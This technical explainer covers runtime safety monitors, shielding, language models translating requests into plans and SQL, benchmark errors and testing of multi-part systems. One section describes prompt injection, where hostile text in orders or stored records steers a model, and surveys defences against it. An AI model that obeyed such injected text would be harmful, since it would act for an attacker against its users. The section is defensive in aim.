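The proof of safety starts with the car in a recoverable state. Every command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state, so if a command fails the check, the trusted controller takes over from a state where it can, by definition, prevent harm. The proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody understands. It does assume that the measured distance, the response time and the braking are right. On a wet road that allows braking of only 3 m/s², for example, the car needs 77 metres to stop instead of 50.

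Moving obstacles make the calculation harder, because the monitor has to find every position that the car and the obstacle could reach in the next few seconds. This is called *reachability analysis*, and it has to finish before the next check. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software recognised an emergency only when the car was about 24 metres from the pedestrian. With the braking assumed above, a monitor would have had to act at 50 metres, or 2.5 seconds before impact. A person can walk more than 3 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to treat anyone within 3 metres of the car's path as a possible obstacle. On a city street with narrow pavements, such a car would hardly move. Practical monitors therefore make assumptions about how people behave, and their guarantees hold only when those assumptions are correct.

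The trusted controller can be hard to verify too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces proof in advance with a check while the system runs. The fallback controller proposes a complete manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, and the monitor verifies it. The system carries out the advanced controller's command only if a verified manoeuvre will still be available afterwards. If the next proposal fails the check, the system carries out the last manoeuvre that passed. Both controllers can therefore be neural networks. In a case study with groups of F-16 fighter aircraft, the method prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

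F-16s also carry a simpler system of this kind, Auto GCAS, which prevents them from flying into the ground. Here the advanced controller is usually the pilot. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the fallback is one fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The aircraft standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, covers methods for bounding the behaviour of complex functions during operation.

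#### Shielding

*Shielding* applies the same idea to single actions. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield as a mechanism that monitors a controller's actions while the system runs and overrides any that would break a formal specification. Researchers use shields mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error and might otherwise take a dangerous action.

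Suppose a warehouse robot moves 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1 between steps. It is moving at speed 1, with two free cells between it and a shelf. If it chooses speed 2, it ends the step right next to the shelf. It can then slow only to speed 1, so it hits the shelf in the next step. The shield therefore forbids speed 2 and allows 0 and 1.

A program can compute these rules in advance by working backwards from collisions. It marks all collisions as bad, then marks any state in which every available action could lead to a bad state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a shield *non-blocking*, because every allowed action leads to a state that also has an allowed action. Without this property, the shield could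 let the robot reach a state where every action is forbidden.

Some actions are only probably safe, such as moving across a slippery floor. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes the risk of every action in every state and forbids those above a limit, such as 0.05. The shield can remove forbidden actions before the learned component chooses, which requires a learning method that accepts a list of permitted actions. It can instead replace a forbidden choice afterwards, which works with any method but can distort the training, since the learned component may be rewarded for an action it did not choose.

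### When the monitor makes the same mistake

In the usual Simplex design, both controllers receive the same sensor data. If the car's detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor lets the advanced controller keep driving, and the trusted controller would not have braked for her either.

Even a small overlap between the main system's failures and the monitor's can greatly increase how often both fail together. Suppose the main system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If these failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 cases. But if a tenth of the main system's misses happen in conditions, such as glare, in which the monitor always fails too, both miss about 11 in 100,000. About 10 of those 11 happen in the shared conditions, so making the monitor more accurate in other conditions would barely change the total.

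If the monitor has its own radar, a detector error no longer causes both the main system and the monitor to fail, but weather can still affect both sensors. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash gave encouraging results for separate emergency braking, but they assumed perfect sensors and so could not test for shared failures. Extra sensors can also interfere with each other, as Volvo and Uber said of their radars.

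A shared assumption can cause a shared failure even if the sensors are separate. If the engineers assumed braking of 5 m/s² but an icy road allows only 1 m/s², the car needs 210 metres to stop, and every switch will come too late. The courier could make the same kind of mistake with a monitor that compares each predicted travel time with the road's usual time. If both times come from the supplier that switched to miles per hour, they will agree but both be wrong once the usual times have had a few weeks to adjust.

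Shields depend on perception in a similar way, because engineers must write a function that translates sensor readings into a state of the shield's model. If the function puts the robot three cells from the shelf when it is two cells away, the shield will permit speed 2. A more cautious shield allows only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the readings. This protects against uncertainty included in the model, but not against a sensor that gives a wrong reading with high confidence. This shield also takes much more computation. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the computation by splitting the problem into connected parts and computing their shields in parallel.

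### When the fallback takes over too often

A cautious monitor can cancel the benefit of the learned component. Suppose the advanced controller makes trips 10% shorter than an older system did, and the trusted controller makes them 30% longer. The gain disappears if the trusted controller is in charge for a quarter of the time. False alarms can also be frequent even when the error rate per check is low. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if one check in 100,000 is a false alarm, the car will brake for no reason about once every three hours.

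Engineers may then be tempted to weaken the monitor. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was such a compromise, and the car covered 20 of the last 24 metres during it. It is better to calculate the boundary more precisely, so that the monitor does not switch in states that are still recoverable. The monitor can also use the current speed and road conditions instead of a fixed distance long enough for the worst case.

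Rapid switching back and forth is a separate problem. If the monitor takes over at 50 metres and returns control at 51, the car may brake and accelerate several times in a few seconds. The usual remedy is to set the thresholds further apart, for instance by returning control only at 80 metres. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control only once the system is both safe and stable. In software, the switch itself can hurt performance. Zhao and colleagues note that two cache policies keep different items in memory, so a program that changes from one to the other starts with extra misses, which any guarantee for the combination has to include.

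In the original Simplex design, the trusted controller stays in charge after a switch, so a single false alarm can remove the benefit of the learned controller for the rest of the trip. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) add a rule for returning control to a neural network and retrain the network after it proposes an unsafe action, which should make later switches rarer. They tested this on a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. Retraining can also make the network worse, but the proof of safety doesn't depend on the network. If the retrained network makes more mistakes, the trusted controller takes over more often and performance suffers.

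## Putting a language model in front of a solver, database or program

The learned components described so far have mostly supplied numbers, such as travel times or row counts, but a language model can write a classical algorithm's entire input. A user types a request in ordinary words, the model turns it into a formal statement, and exact software processes that statement. The software may be a planner, a solver for logic or scheduling problems, a database, or a program that expects a record with fixed fields.

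This design is appealing because the courier's dispatcher does not have to learn a query language, and the database counts every late parcel instead of estimating the number. But the software's guarantee covers only the formal statement, and no proof shows that the statement means what the dispatcher meant. These systems therefore typically fail by correctly answering a different question from the one the user asked.

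### From a request to a plan

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the design on a household robot. It used PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, which splits each problem into two files. A human expert writes the domain file once, listing the possible actions, when each is allowed and what it changes. The problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The language model GPT-4 wrote this file, with one worked example in its prompt.

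The user asked the robot, which has one gripper, to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can on the side table. The request went through these steps:

1. GPT-4 listed the objects: four places, a bottle and a can.
2. It wrote down the starting facts, such as that the gripper is empty and that the pantry is at a distance of 20 from the coffee table.
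3. It wrote the goal (bottle at the pantry, can at the recycling bin) and an instruction to minimise the total cost.
4. A classical planner searched for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
5. The robot carried out the plan.

The side table and the bin are on the way to the pantry, so with the planner, the robot took the bottle along, put it down to deal with the can, and picked it up again, at a total cost of 22. Without the planner, GPT-4 had the robot deliver the bottle first and go back for the can, at a cost of 31.

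If GPT-4 had swapped the two destinations in the goal, the file would still have been valid PDDL, and the planner would have found an optimal plan for putting the soup can in the pantry and throwing away the mustard.

Other mistakes are easier to notice. Without a worked example, GPT-4 wrote a problem file for a puzzle with five stacked blocks that used a made-up term, `empty`, and left out the fact that the bottom block is on the table. A planner that checks the file against the domain file rejects the unknown term. Under the puzzle's usual rules, the arm cannot pick up the bottom block without the missing fact, so the planner reports that no plan exists.

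In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 combined with a solver on 20 problems in each of seven domains. With a worked example, the combination found the best plan for 90% of the block puzzles and 85% of the crate-storage problems, but for none of the floor-tile painting problems. Without the example, it solved no problems in any domain. Most failures came from badly specified problem files, such as files that did not state which tiles were next to each other. These results show where the design tends to fail, but GPT-4 is several generations old, so its success rates are a poor guide to current models.

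The same method works for logic and constraint problems. Suppose the dispatcher writes that Ana works on Saturday only if Ben does. The correct formal rule is that if Ana works, Ben works, but a model might reverse it to say that if Ben works, Ana works. The solver may then return a rota with Ana alone on Saturday, which satisfies the reversed rule but breaks the dispatcher's.

### Errors of form and errors of meaning

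An error of form, such as a missing bracket or a nonexistent column name, breaks the rules of the formal language. The parser or the database rejects the statement and reports why. An error of meaning produces a valid statement that doesn't match the request. A parser can't detect this error, because it checks only whether the statement follows the rules of the language.

The second kind can arise in many ways in database queries. Suppose the dispatcher asks which drivers had no late parcels last week. The model writes a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, that selects every driver who is not in the list of drivers with late parcels. The query looks correct, but it returns nobody if even one late parcel has no driver recorded, because the list then contains an unknown entry, which SQL treats as a possible match for every driver. The query raises no error, so the dispatcher may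 conclude that every driver had a late parcel. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) is a set of test questions built around traps of this sort.

People who write queries for a living make such mistakes too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test question about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The database function expects the longitude first, but the person who wrote the official answer put the latitude first, so the query looked up the weather in north-western Ukraine.

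Developers can force a language model's output to fit a schema, so that it always has the right fields and types. This removes most errors of form but not errors of meaning. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further than most by having a small model fill the slots of a fixed query plan instead of writing SQL. The model chooses columns, operations and filter values from lists, and a hand-written compiler turns the plan into SQL, so the model can't make a syntax error or invent a filter value.

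LuthorSQL nevertheless answered only 59.4% of 1,534 questions correctly in BIRD, a widely used benchmark of questions about large databases. Some of the failures come from its fixed plan, which can't express every query, so even a model that always filled the plan's slots correctly would have reached only 83.4%. The model lost the other 24 percentage points mostly by making wrong choices in valid SQL, though some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's answers.

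The schema also needs a value such as "not stated", like the "no prediction" marker for travel times. Otherwise the model has to make up a weight when an order has none.

### Five fields at 99%

Extracting fields from documents is the simplest version of the design, and a high accuracy per field can be misleading. Suppose the courier receives orders as emails and scanned forms, and a model extracts five fields from each: the address, the date, the delivery window, the weight and a phone number. If each field is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the share of records with no error is

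0.99⁵ = 0.951.

About 490 of every 10,000 records therefore reach the next program with at least one error. If a van delivers 50 parcels, the chance that all 50 records are correct is 0.951⁵⁰, or about 8%. For 99% of records to be fully correct, each field would have to be correct about 99.8% of the time.

Errors in real documents are seldom independent, since a bad scan can spoil several fields at once. At 99% accuracy per field, the number of wrong records among the 10,000 is at least 100, if all the errors fall in the same records, and at most 500, if no record has more than one error.

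A schema check rejects "heavy" as a weight but accepts 80 kg when the correct weight is 8 kg. It also accepts either reading of the date "3/4", which means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. Catching such errors takes a second source of information. For example, the software can check that the postcode matches the street, and the depot can weigh the parcel. Not every field is worth this effort, but an address is more worth checking than a phone number, because a wrong address changes the route for everyone else on the van while a wrong phone number only annoys the driver.

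### How often the query is right

Researchers have measured translation into SQL far more recently than Liu and colleagues measured translation into PDDL. A typical test runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results.

Memon and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that could inspect the database and try up to eight queries before answering. It correctly answered 77.3% of 796 BIRD questions and 97.4% of 227 new questions about databases published after the model's training. The new questions were easier, and language models did most of the checking. BIRD also supplies an expert's hint with each question, which ordinary users don't provide.

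The new databases matter because much of the older material was in the model's training data. Given only a question and the name of a database, with no description of its tables, Opus reproduced between 48% and 92% of the reference queries word for word, depending on the benchmark. Still, the agent seems not to have relied on memorized queries. When Memon and colleagues renamed every table and column and reworded the questions, its accuracy stayed at about 72% on the questions they tested.

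Large databases are harder for language models. Mishra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4o on invented company databases of three sizes. The percentages for these two models count only queries that ran, so the share of all questions answered correctly is lower.

| Model | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | BIRD, with expert hints | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | Databases newer than its training | 97.4% |
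| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 tables | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 50 tables | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 170 tables | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10 tables | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | About 50 tables | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | About 170 tables | 57.2% |

In the two larger database sizes, most of GPT-4o's failures were queries that ran but returned the wrong result. One reason is that names stop being informative in databases this large. A column called STATUS may appear in several tables and mean something different in each. Old systems also leave duplicates, so customers appear under the headings customer, party, client and counterparty.

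Companies apply rules that are not in the database. The courier may count a parcel as late only after a 15-minute grace period, or exclude cancelled orders from every report. *GROUND* (2026) says the main public benchmarks do not set out to test such approved definitions and required filters. It cites a benchmark, built from private company data, on which models that excel in public tests did poorly. A firm can define its terms once and have the model refer to them by name, which at least stops the model from using a different meaning of "late" for each question.

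#### Errors in the benchmarks

The reference answers are often wrong as well. Jin and colleagues had an AI agent flag suspicious questions and human experts decide each case. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) from part of BIRD. In one version of *Spider 2.0*, a harder benchmark whose databases often have more than 1,000 columns, 76 of the 121 public answers (62.8%) contained errors. The most common type of error in both was misunderstanding the data or the database's structure.

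These errors change which system looks best. Jin and colleagues took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors, and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. With only 100 questions, the new ranking is rough too, but the old one was a poor basis for a firm choosing a system.

A flawed test can also pass a wrong query. One BIRD question asks for the slowest lap in a motor race, and the database stores lap times as text. Text sorting puts "11:00" before "2:00", so a query that doesn't convert the times ranks an 11-minute lap as faster than a 2-minute one. The test did not catch this mistake until Jin and colleagues added an 11-minute lap to the data.

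High scores therefore need careful reading. XLANG Lab, which runs Spider 2.0, lists a top score of 90.31 on the version that Jin and colleagues examined. The benchmark's reference queries have changed since their audit, so this score does not contradict their findings. But seven of the answers they examined required a system to remove quotation marks that the question did not mention. A system can pass such questions only by learning the benchmark's conventions, which do not help the courier. A firm's best evidence is how well a system answers a few hundred of the firm's own questions, using answers checked by someone who knows the data.

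### Sending the error message back

When a parser or checker rejects the model's output, the software can add the error message to the prompt and ask for another attempt. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) builds a general design around this loop. The language model drafts a plan, and a set of checkers called critics examines it. Some critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible at that point in the plan, and others judge style. A controller collects the critics' feedback and writes the next prompt. The loop continues until every correctness critic accepts the plan or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

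This is a propose-and-check design, unlike *LLM+P*, where the planner searches for the plan. Kambhampati and colleagues chose it because a checker can be simpler than a solver, several checkers are easy to combine, and the model may propose plans for problems that no existing solver's language can express. They concede that a solver is far more efficient when one is available.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the share of problems solved rose to 82% for block puzzles and 70% for delivery problems. It was only about 10% for block puzzles with disguised names, because the model rarely proposed anything worth correcting. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to travel plans with budgets and other constraints. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early model, ten rounds gave about six times as many acceptable plans as the best prompting methods,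 which had managed only 0.7%, so the great majority of plans still failed.

A plan that passes is guaranteed to be correct only according to the checker's description of the problem. If the traveller can't climb stairs and no critic tests for stairs, the loop will approve a fourth-floor room in a hotel without a lift. The travel system also has the model convert each plan from prose into a structured format that the critics can read. If the conversion drops one night at the hotel, the budget critic calculates too low a total and approves a plan that the traveller can't afford.

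The loop helps with database queries only when they produce an error message. If a query names a column that does not exist, the model can use the message to fix it. The query about drivers without late parcels ran without an error and returned an empty list, so there was no message to send back.

Feedback can even introduce an error of meaning. Suppose the solver reports that the courier's rota has no solution because two of the dispatcher's rules conflict. The model may delete one of the rules and try again. The dispatcher then receives a rota that passes every remaining check but breaks a rule she stated. To prevent this, the software can store the rules once she has approved them and let the model reword them, but require it to ask her before removing any.

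#### Comparing several translations

Having the model translate the same request in several ways sometimes reveals errors of meaning. LuthorSQL produces up to 32 different queries for each question, runs them all, and groups them by result. A second model scores each query against the question, and the system returns the result of the highest-scoring query. On the 796 BIRD questions, this raised accuracy to 59.1%, from 49.1% with the first query alone.

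If the best group of results scores far above the next, LuthorSQL answers by itself. Otherwise it passes the question to Claude Opus 5.5, which is more accurate but more expensive. On the 227 new questions, this cost a third less than sending every question to Opus through its API, with almost the same accuracy (95.2% against 95.6%). On 348 BIRD questions, it saved about as much but was 2 percentage points less accurate. Translations that agree can still be wrong, because they may all misread the question in the same way.

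The most direct check is to show the user what the formal statement means before running it. For the robot, this would be a line such as "soup can to pantry, mustard bottle to recycling bin". A hand-written program should produce that line from the formal statement, because a language model may repeat the user's request instead of describing a faulty statement.

### Do stronger models still need the solver?

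Results from newer models largely contradict the 2024 argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that language models cannot plan on their own. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning problems in eight domains. Some of the problems need plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per problem.

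Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings, much like the disguised block puzzles on which the feedback loop had done so badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. It identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so familiarity may have helped there, but it solved only slightly fewer problems than before in the other four.

Results varied widely by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Using the better system for each domain would have solved 279 of the 360 problems, more than either solved alone, but that choice depends on already knowing the results.

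A strong model can now replace the search in some cases, but Corrêa and colleagues still used an exact program, VAL, to check every plan and reject the invalid ones, because the models do not guarantee a valid plan. Any valid plan counted as a success, however long. Classical planners keep a clear lead at proving that no better plan exists, which a courier who wants the quickest route would need. They also run on one processor core and often finish within seconds, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy.

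The experiment also started from finished PDDL files, so it did not test whether the models could write those files from a user's request. A model that plans without a solver still has to interpret the request, and it can misread the soup can's destination just as easily. A model can hardly replace a database, because the answer depends on rows that the model has never seen.

### Hostile text in the input

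A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a document that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. In the courier's system, the text could arrive in a customer's order, a traffic report, or a stored comment that a database query returns to the model. Unlike poisoned training data, an injected instruction doesn't change the model itself, only what the model does with its current input, which may include writing a query or calling a program.

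*SQL injection* is an older version of the same problem. Early web programs pasted a visitor's words into a query, and the database could not distinguish them from the programmer's commands. The solution was the *parameterised query*, in which the programmer sets the query's structure first and leaves gaps for the values, and the database treats whatever fills the gaps as data. This works because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to separate commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that language models have no equivalent internal boundary, so other software has to enforce one.

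A rule in the prompt is the easiest defence, but a weak one. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested rules that told models to refuse certain outputs, such as commands that delete data. The rules held for every model in all four tests in which the user made the harmful request directly. When the instruction arrived indirectly, they held for only some models. The paper recommends treating such rules as a guardrail, not as the final security boundary.

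Stronger defences limit what the model's output can do:

- With parameterised templates, people write the queries in advance. The model only chooses a template and supplies the values.
- An *allow-list* names the permitted operations and tables, and the software rejects everything else. A list of forbidden commands is weaker because somebody has to think of every dangerous one.
- Under *least privilege*, the program's database account can do only what the task requires. If the account can only read, and only the rows that this user may see, a manipulated query cannot delete anything or reveal another customer's orders.
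- Some systems keep untrusted text away from control flow, which is the choice of what the program does next. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL, which derives the sequence of steps from the trusted user's request and limits how other data can influence it.

Parameterised queries alone are not enough if the language model writes the query's structure. The database keeps the values separate, but hostile text may already have influenced which table the query reads.

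These defences can reduce how many questions a system answers correctly. LuthorSQL gives a rough idea of the loss from restricting queries, although its developers designed it for speed, not security. Its fixed plan can express 84.6% of the reference queries in BIRD, so about one legitimate question in seven falls outside it. Its overall accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 62.6% for the model it is based on, which writes SQL freely. A firm with routine questions would probably lose less. Least privilege need not limit a system that only answers questions. The Opus agent reached its 97.4% with a read-only database tool.

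Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. A system called StruQ gives instructions and data separate channels, but *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that it needs a specially trained model and a changed interface, which may be impractical for a firm that rents its model from a supplier. CaMeL and similar systems depend on policies that somebody writes beforehand, and a policy can be so strict that it blocks ordinary work or so loose that it lets the attack through. The courier can measure how much ordinary work a policy blocks by running a month of past requests with it switched on.

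Data can be false even when it is perfectly separated from instructions. A hostile customer who can no longer add a step to the program can still enter a false address or claim that a 30 kg parcel weighs 3 kg. Both values pass the schema, the allow-list and the parameterised query, so the courier still needs the postcode check and the scale at the depot.

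## Testing, updating and finding the faulty part

An engineer can test the courier's travel-time model and its route planner separately, find nothing wrong with either, and still release a system that sends vans on bad routes. The model's test averages the prediction error over all roads, so it misses the optimiser's curse, the planner's tendency to pick roads whose predicted times are too short. The planner's test uses maps invented by programmers, who may not have thought of every value the model can produce. Neither test runs the code that connects the two parts.

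That code causes much of the trouble in practice. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2024) examined 100 open-source projects that use language models, along with more than 3,000 of their issue reports. It identified 18 common patterns of faulty integration, and 77% of the projects had more than three types of defect. *LIDL* (2026) explains that such defects often arise from the interaction between the code and the model, for instance when the model's answer lacks the structure the program expects. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) catalogues the programming habits that lead to this and similar mismatches.

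Evidence from large companies also suggests that faults often lie outside the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (October 2025) traces many severe incidents to changes in incoming data, such as unexpected gaps. These sources may understate the share of incidents caused by the model, because people report a crash more readily than a slightly worse answer.

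### An order of tests

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first and to let a new version affect real deliveries only at the end:

1. Test each part alone. The engineer measures the model's error on past trips held back from training. She compares the planner's routes on small random maps with those of a slow program that tries every route.
2. Send deliberately bad values through the interface.
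3. Run the whole system on recorded data.
4. Run it on live data beside the old system, without acting on its output.
5. Release it to a few vans, then to more, with software that restores the old version if something goes wrong.

For the interface test, the engineer writes down the correct response to each bad value before trying it. The courier's list might include a time of −3 minutes, an empty batch, a batch from yesterday and a batch twice the permitted size. It should also include NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. Every size comparison with NaN is false, so a check that rejects times below 0 or above 180 lets NaN through, while a check that accepts only times from 0 to 180 stops it. The two checks give the same result for every ordinary number, so only a test with NaN would reveal the difference. At Cloudflare, a test file with 201 features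 would have crashed the new proxy before any customer depended on it.

A *backtest*, which is a run on recorded data, can reveal losses that an average hides. Suppose the new system saves half a minute on 95% of trips but adds 5 minutes to the 5% that cross the river. The average trip is still about 0.2 minutes shorter, so the engineer has to look at the river trips separately. The backtest must also use the data as they originally arrived, with gaps and late reports, because the planner will not have the corrected version when it is in use.

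In a *shadow test*, the new system receives the same live data as the old one, and software records what the new system would have done. Uber reported in an article that it used shadow tests for over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning. These tests expose faults that tests on recorded data can miss, such as a model that takes 40 seconds when the planner waits only 10. They also narrow down the cases an engineer needs to examine. If the two systems agree on 9,600 of 10,000 routes, the engineer can focus on the 400 that the release would change. But the vans follow only the old routes, so nobody learns how long the new ones would have taken.

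#### Releasing in stages

Only a real release can measure that. Engineers call a release to a small share of traffic a *canary*. Uber's platform returns to the last good version if the error rate, response time or processor load crosses a limit. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes such a rollback from a fallback, which replaces the model with a strong heuristic. The courier needs both, because a fault in the traffic feed would make the old model fail too.

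A rollback has to restore everything that changed, including thresholds and correction factors. If the firm restores the old model but keeps the new threshold, it runs a combination nobody has tested.

Automatic reversal works well for crashes but poorly for small losses of quality. Suppose the courier delivers 10,000 parcels a day, 4% of them late, and the new system would raise the late share to 5%. If the new system handles 500 parcels a day, or 5% of the total, chance alone moves the late share among them by about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the real change. After nine days and 4,500 parcels, the chance variation is about 0.3 points and the rise stands out. A rule that compares single days would either miss the loss or keep reversing good releases.

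Releasing one change at a time also helps. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises itself in rounds. In one round it adopted seven changes that were each safe alone but together reversed the balance between its two kinds of error. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten further rounds did not undo this.

#### Declines that the tests miss

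Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how a fault can pass most of these tests. In August 2025, three bugs in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude language models made some answers worse. One bug sent short requests to servers configured for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests over the servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour.

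Anthropic had tested with benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups. The benchmarks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live system.

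Those measures did not prevent a similar failure later. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests missed three faulty changes to Claude Code, its programming tool. Employees were using different builds from customers, one bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. For the courier, this means testing the version that drivers will use, including on a tablet left idle overnight.

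Sculley and colleagues argue that tests before release are not enough in a changing world, so they also recommend monitoring the system afterwards. One measure compares the distribution of predictions with the distribution of real outcomes. The courier could compare predicted and actual minutes for each district every hour. A sudden gap usually means something has changed, although a model that always predicted the average would pass this check. They also recommend *action limits*, which raise an alarm when the system does something unusually often, such as rerouting half the vans at once.

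### Finding the faulty part

Suppose monitoring shows that a van took 65 minutes when the best route would have taken 40. If the firm has stored every intermediate value, an engineer can repeat the calculation, replacing one part's output at a time with the correct value.

She first gives the model corrected traffic data. The planner still returns the 65-minute route, so bad data did not cause the delay. She then gives the planner the real travel times, and it returns the 40-minute route. The planner works, which leaves the model and the interface. The model's output for one road was 18 minutes, but the planner's log shows 0.3 minutes. The interface had treated the 18 minutes as 18 seconds.

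Leis and colleagues used the same technique on databases when they gave the optimiser true row counts. The technique requires the true values, which the courier doesn't have for roads that had no sensors and that no van used that day. The part that raises the first alarm may not be the faulty one. *SETA* (2026) warns that an early error can pass every check on the part where it occurs and cause a visible failure only in a later part.

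#### Correcting one part by hand

For many components, people have to create the correct outputs. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues paid people to do this for a system that captions photographs. The system has three learned components in a chain. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, each with a score. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the picture. A reranker then compares the captions with the picture and selects one.

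Workers on a crowdsourcing site first judged the captions for 1,000 images. Others then corrected the components' outputs by adding and removing words in the detector's lists, deleting captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and choosing the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers put each corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components as usual, and had workers judge the new captions.

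| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector's words | 68.0% |
| Language model's captions | 59.3% |
| Reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The corrections showed the designers that a better reranker would help more than a better detector, although they had expected the detector to matter most. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, and the designers learned this before anyone had spent months building a better reranker.

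The comparison somewhat favours the reranker. It runs last, so no later component can spoil the correction, and people chose the captions that other people then judged. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the ten, so better reranking could not have helped. The figures also assume perfect repairs, so a designer still has to estimate how much of each repair is achievable and what resources it would take.

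Some corrections made the captions worse. Correcting only the objects in the detector's lists raised the satisfactory share to 69.1%, but correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. For one picture of a teddy bear with glasses, workers removed the incorrect word "computer". The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so the new caption described a person instead. Nushi and colleagues use the term *non-monotonic error* for cases where a better input to one component produces a worse final result.

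#### Faults in chains of language-model steps

*CausalFlow* (2026) applies the same idea to programs in which language models carry out a task in many steps. It replaces one step of a failed run, keeps the earlier steps and reruns the later ones. It identifies a step as responsible for the failure if at least one of several replacements makes the run succeed.

This test can give wrong results when the later steps are random. Suppose each rerun has a 30% chance of success regardless of the replacement. With five replacements, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so most steps would appear responsible for the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead repeats each step under the same conditions and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

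Single failures remain hard to explain. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found that automatic methods were better at identifying the parts that fail most often across many runs than at finding the cause of one failure.

#### When two parts have adapted to each other

Sometimes there is no definite answer to which part is at fault. Suppose the model predicts every motorway time 6 minutes too low. The planner's programmers have noticed this and made the planner add 6 minutes to every motorway time, so the routes are good. Then a new motorway tunnel opens. The model happens to predict its time correctly, at 10 minutes, but the planner still adds 6 and uses 16, so vans avoid the tunnel.

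The modelling team can say that its prediction was perfect, and the programmers that their correction works on every other motorway. Removing the correction would fix the tunnel's time but make the times for all the other motorways wrong. Lowering the model's prediction for the tunnel to 4 minutes would fix the route, but the prediction would then be wrong.

Nobody can say for certain which part is at fault until somebody specifies what each part should do. If the specification requires the model to output average minutes, the model is wrong on the old motorways, the extra 6 minutes should not be there, and the two teams have to change their parts together. Nushi and colleagues make a similar point about a caption that mentioned a blender where there was none, a mistake that any of three parts could have prevented. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had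 built an unlikely sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the score.

Automatic methods settle such cases by convention. When no single correction would fully repair a failure, *DCFA* (2026) attributes the failure to the step whose correction would reduce it most. *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values, which divide the blame according to each step's average effect across combinations of steps. If two steps contribute equally, each gets half, which is fair but does not identify which one the engineer should change.

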